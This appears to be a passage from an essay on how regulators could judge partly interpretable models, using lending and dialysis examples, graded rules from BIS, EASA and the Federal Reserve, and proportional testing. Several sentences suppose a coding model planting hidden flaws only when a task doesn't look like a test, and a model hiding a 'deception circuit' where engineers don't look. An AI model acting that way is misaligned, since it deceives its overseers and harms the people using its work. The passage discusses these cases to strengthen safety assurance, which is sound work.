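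Another approach tests one factor at a time. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) looks for conditions under which a model almost always gives the same answer, whatever its other inputs. In its example, a model almost always predicts a salary of $50,000 or less for anyone not educated beyond high school. If a lender's network refuses nearly everyone with five missed payments, the lender can give an applicant with five missed payments that reason without knowing what the remainder represents. The rule doesn't explain decisions about applicants who don't meet its condition.

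An average reversal rate can also hide large differences between people. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that larger autoencoders mostly have large errors on the same passages as smaller ones, and that the network's activity could predict over 90% of the variation in the size of the error. This evidence comes from language models, but it counts against treating the unexplained remainder as independent noise. A lender's reversal rate of 7% could be 1% among salaried applicants and 40% among the 15% who are self-employed, so a regulator should ask for the rate in each group.

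### Showing that nothing harmful is present

A remainder that is tiny on average can still do serious harm. Suppose the named part is as before, but the remainder is zero for 999 applicants in 1,000 and −3 for the other one, who is always someone paying a dialysis clinic. The remainder's variance is about 0.009, so *c* is 0.991. The remainder reverses about one decision in 2,000, since half of the affected applicants would have been refused anyway. Both figures are better than in any earlier example, yet the network refuses nearly every dialysis patient who applies.

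Random testing could easily miss this. A sample of 1,000 applicants has a 37% chance of including no dialysis patients. The problem is worse for a coding model that inserts a hidden flaw in one task in 1,000, because it might do so only in tasks that don't look like tests.

To rule out such a danger, an auditor has to know the largest effect the unnamed remainder could ever have, not its average effect. *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) assesses a model by finding the input on which it differs most from a trusted reference model. This calculation is exact and efficient for decision trees and additive models because their structure is simple. For neural networks, the paper discusses possible approaches and the research still needed. This is a strong argument for using readable models even if nobody reads them, since a computer does the search.

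*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of very small, one-layer networks on a toy task, picking the largest of several numbers. The better the researchers understood a network, the shorter a proof they could write. But small errors with no recognisable structure built up through the calculation and became a key obstacle to short proofs. The paper suggests that future work might settle for estimates of typical behaviour instead of worst-case guarantees. Such estimates could help with Anna's letter, but they would not give the protection against rare cases that a safety claim needs.

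Without such a bound, how much engineers learn from finding nothing harmful depends on how much of the model they searched. Barez and colleagues imagine engineers who find no "deception circuit", a group of connected features that produces deception, after examining 30% of a model's computations. Suppose the engineers had put the chance of such a circuit existing at 10% and thought it equally likely to be anywhere in the model. Even if they were certain to detect any circuit in the part they examined, finding none would lower that chance only to about 7%. Examining 99% would lower it to about 0.1%. Both figures would also be too low if the model had learned to keep such a circuit where engineers don't look.

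Barez and colleagues want researchers to report what they covered, for example by saying they found no such circuit among the connections with the strongest measured influence. They also warn that a detailed explanation can seem complete when it isn't. One team explained how small networks learned a type of abstract arithmetic, a second team showed the explanation was incomplete, and a third found that both accounts left something out.

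### Existing proposals for graded rules

Because the evidence needed varies so much, a regulator could ask for more of it as the unnamed remainder and the stakes grow. The closest published proposal is *Managing Explanations* (2025) from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. It suggests that financial regulators could let firms use a complex model that doesn't meet the regulators' explanation standards if it performs clearly and significantly better than simpler models. It says such waivers should cover only models whose "explainability gap is limited", taking into account how risky the use is. Firms might then have to test the model's stability often, monitor its outputs and provide more human oversight.

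The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a similar idea. In a 2024 concept paper, it accepts that developers may not always be able to open the "AI black box" far enough. When they can't, it asks them to add protection "commensurate with the residual risk/unknown", such as a monitor that hands control to a conventional backup system. This protection can make up for gaps in explanation or in the evidence about how the model learned, but not for gaps in the safety assessment. EASA said it would at first accept machine learning only outside the most critical functions. In a conference paper, EASA (2026) adds that the effort should depend on how much people rely on the system, and that a tool may need no separate approval if someone independently verifies all its outputs.

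The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other American bank regulators, says that testing should be as rigorous as a model's complexity and importance warrant. The guidance is weaker than a requirement, because regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. The FDA's exemption for software whose basis doctors can review is also a graded rule, but with only two grades.

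None of these schemes bases the amount of evidence it requires on how often unnamed features change decisions. A regulator might be able to do that with a calculation like the one above.

### Reviewing the close cases

A regulator could accept named reasons when the decision is clear and require a person to review the other decisions. If the lender can switch off the unnamed remainder for each applicant, it needs to review only the decisions that change when it does so. If it knows only the remainder's typical size, it has to review every applicant whose named part is too close to zero. In the last column below, "too close" means within two of the remainder's standard deviations of zero.

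| Named share of variance | Decisions the remainder reverses | Decisions within the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 15% | 68% |
| 0.95 | 7% | 35% |
| 0.99 | 3% | 16% |

Outside the margin, the remainder would reverse about one decision in 200 when the named share is 0.80, and fewer when it is higher. But a lender that had to review 68% of its applicants would make little use of the model, so the rule is practical only if the lender can switch off the remainder or has named nearly everything. The figures would be lower for a lender whose typical applicant is well above the threshold, because fewer applicants would be close to it.

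Researchers have built models that divide cases in a related way. *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019) uses a readable model to decide some cases and a black box to decide the others, and defines transparency as the share of cases the readable model handles. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) uses the same definition to measure how much accuracy a developer gives up for each increase in transparency. This suits a developer who wants to balance the two, but it could serve applicants badly. If the readable model takes the easy cases, the people with the most reason to contest a decision get no readable account of it.

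Sending those cases to a person helps only if the person decides them well. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes systems that learn when to pass a judgement to a human expert, and it allows for experts who make mistakes. A regulator should also allow for mistakes by reviewers, and compare them with the model on close cases before requiring a review. The apartment experiments suggest that the reviewer should also assess Anna's file before seeing the score.

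### Asking for tests in proportion to the remainder

If the remainder reverses few decisions, it can't cause many mistakes, so the developer should need less evidence about it. Suppose a hospital has already tested how well a model's named features diagnose fractures, and will let the remainder wrongly reverse at most 1% of all diagnoses. With a named share of 0.99, the remainder reverses about 3% of diagnoses, so the hospital has to show that fewer than a third of those reversals are mistakes. It can show this with 95% confidence by checking eight randomly chosen reversals and finding that all of them are right. The same check would take 20 reversals with a named share of 0.95, and 43 with a share of 0.80.

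This rule gives developers a reason to name more features, because each correct name reduces the testing they have to do. The rule works less well for loans, because the lender would have to lend to some applicants like Anna to find out whether refusing them was a mistake.

The rule fails completely for the dialysis patients. The remainder reverses one in 2,000 of their decisions, far below the hospital's 1% limit, so the developer wouldn't have to check any reversals. Testing in proportion to the average remainder gives reasonable evidence that most stated reasons are true, but it can't support a claim that nothing harmful is present.

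### Limiting use to the conditions measured

A remainder that is small for one group of people or kind of text may be large for another. A regulator could therefore allow a model only for the groups and kinds of text on which the developer has measured its remainder. EASA's 2024 paper has a similar objective for performance, under which developers should build systems that check whether their inputs stay within the range and distribution for which the developers can guarantee performance. BIS suggests that banks might use complex models to calculate their required capital only for certain kinds of risk and exposure. The Federal Reserve's guidance mentions limiting a model's use when a bank urgently needs it before validation is finished.

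Using a model for only one kind of text may also shrink the part of its activity that people can't name. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared autoencoders trained only on clinical text with general-purpose ones for the same Google language model. The clinical versions reconstructed the model's activity with less error, but more of that error was nonlinear, meaning that a weighted sum of the activity couldn't predict it. A hospital that used the model only for clinical notes could therefore name more of what it does, but the rest would be harder to study.

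Limits on use protect against unfamiliar inputs better than against familiar but rare ones. Dialysis patients were presumably among the lender's applicants all along, so a check for unusual inputs might not flag them. The developer would also have to remeasure the remainder after retraining the model.

### Stopping when someone names a fault

One verified fault is good evidence whatever the unnamed features turn out to be, so a regulator could require a firm to stop the affected use as soon as someone confirms one. BIS suggests that, if a model could seriously harm customers or the firm, banks could be required to be ready to stop using it quickly once they find a relevant flaw. It also proposes circuit breakers, which halt a model automatically in extreme situations. Under Anthropic's sketch, a model would be withdrawn if its most worrying features activated more than a few times.

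Restrictions should apply only to the affected uses of a model. The asthma pattern made the pneumonia model unsafe for deciding who should go home, but not for an insurer's forecasts. Labels for internal features are also often wrong, so a worrying label should lead to a quick test, with a temporary pause if the possible harm is serious. Otherwise a hospital's scheduling software could be shut down because of a mislabelled "deception" feature.

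On its own, the rule would discourage firms from looking for faults, because a lender that names nothing will never have to stop. The rule therefore works better alongside tests that increase with how much is left unnamed, which give firms a reason to name features, and outside auditors who are free to look for faults themselves.

### The objection that thresholds are arbitrary

The arithmetic doesn't determine whether a 7% reversal rate is acceptable. BIS accepts that explainability is a matter of degree and that the acceptable level depends on context and on who is judging. Barez and colleagues generally favour letting developers release models that meet "rigorously defined pragmatic thresholds", but they make an exception for high-stakes domains, where people most want a naming requirement.

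Other industries set such levels anyway. Feakins and colleagues describe the British principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Whoever is responsible for a risk has to keep reducing it until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. By that principle, a lender would have to name another feature if doing so took a week's work and prevented hundreds of reversals, but not if it took a year's work and prevented two. Carmakers and others also use graded integrity levels, which require more risk reduction for more dangerous functions, although engineers have long had reservations about them.

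A threshold is easier to defend when people can tell what it means. Few people could say whether naming 95% of the variance is enough, but they can debate whether a lender with 100,000 applicants may give 7,000 of them an explanation that would have led to the opposite decision. If they would accept only 1,000, the named features have to account for about 99.9% of the variance. Requiring testing in proportion to the unnamed remainder also avoids a sharp cut-off, since a slightly larger remainder means slightly more testing instead of a ban.

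### The objection that nobody can measure the remainder

This objection is more serious for large models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that researchers use "dark matter", a nickname for what sparse autoencoders leave out, to refer to several different quantities, which can't be used interchangeably to estimate how much is unexplained. Barez and colleagues argue that describing a network in human terms always loses information, and that researchers can't easily estimate how much, because they would have to understand the network to know what they had left out.

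If a model gives yes-or-no answers and has a separate channel for unnamed information, a developer can switch the channel off and count how many decisions reverse. This avoids much of this difficulty, because nobody has to understand the channel to switch it off. The count is less reliable if the developer has to cut the unnamed part out of an ordinary network, because the damaged network may behave in ways the original never would.

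It also isn't clear what would count as a reversal for a model that writes programs. Switching off the remainder might change a thousand lines of code, most of them harmlessly, and the change that matters could be one missing security check. The Federal Reserve's guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, and BIS expects that the difficulty of explaining large language models may limit financial firms to using them for low-risk activities. For now, a regulator could apply these calculations to credit scores and some diagnostic tools. For a general-purpose model, named features can show that a fault is present, but a developer needs other evidence to show that there are none.
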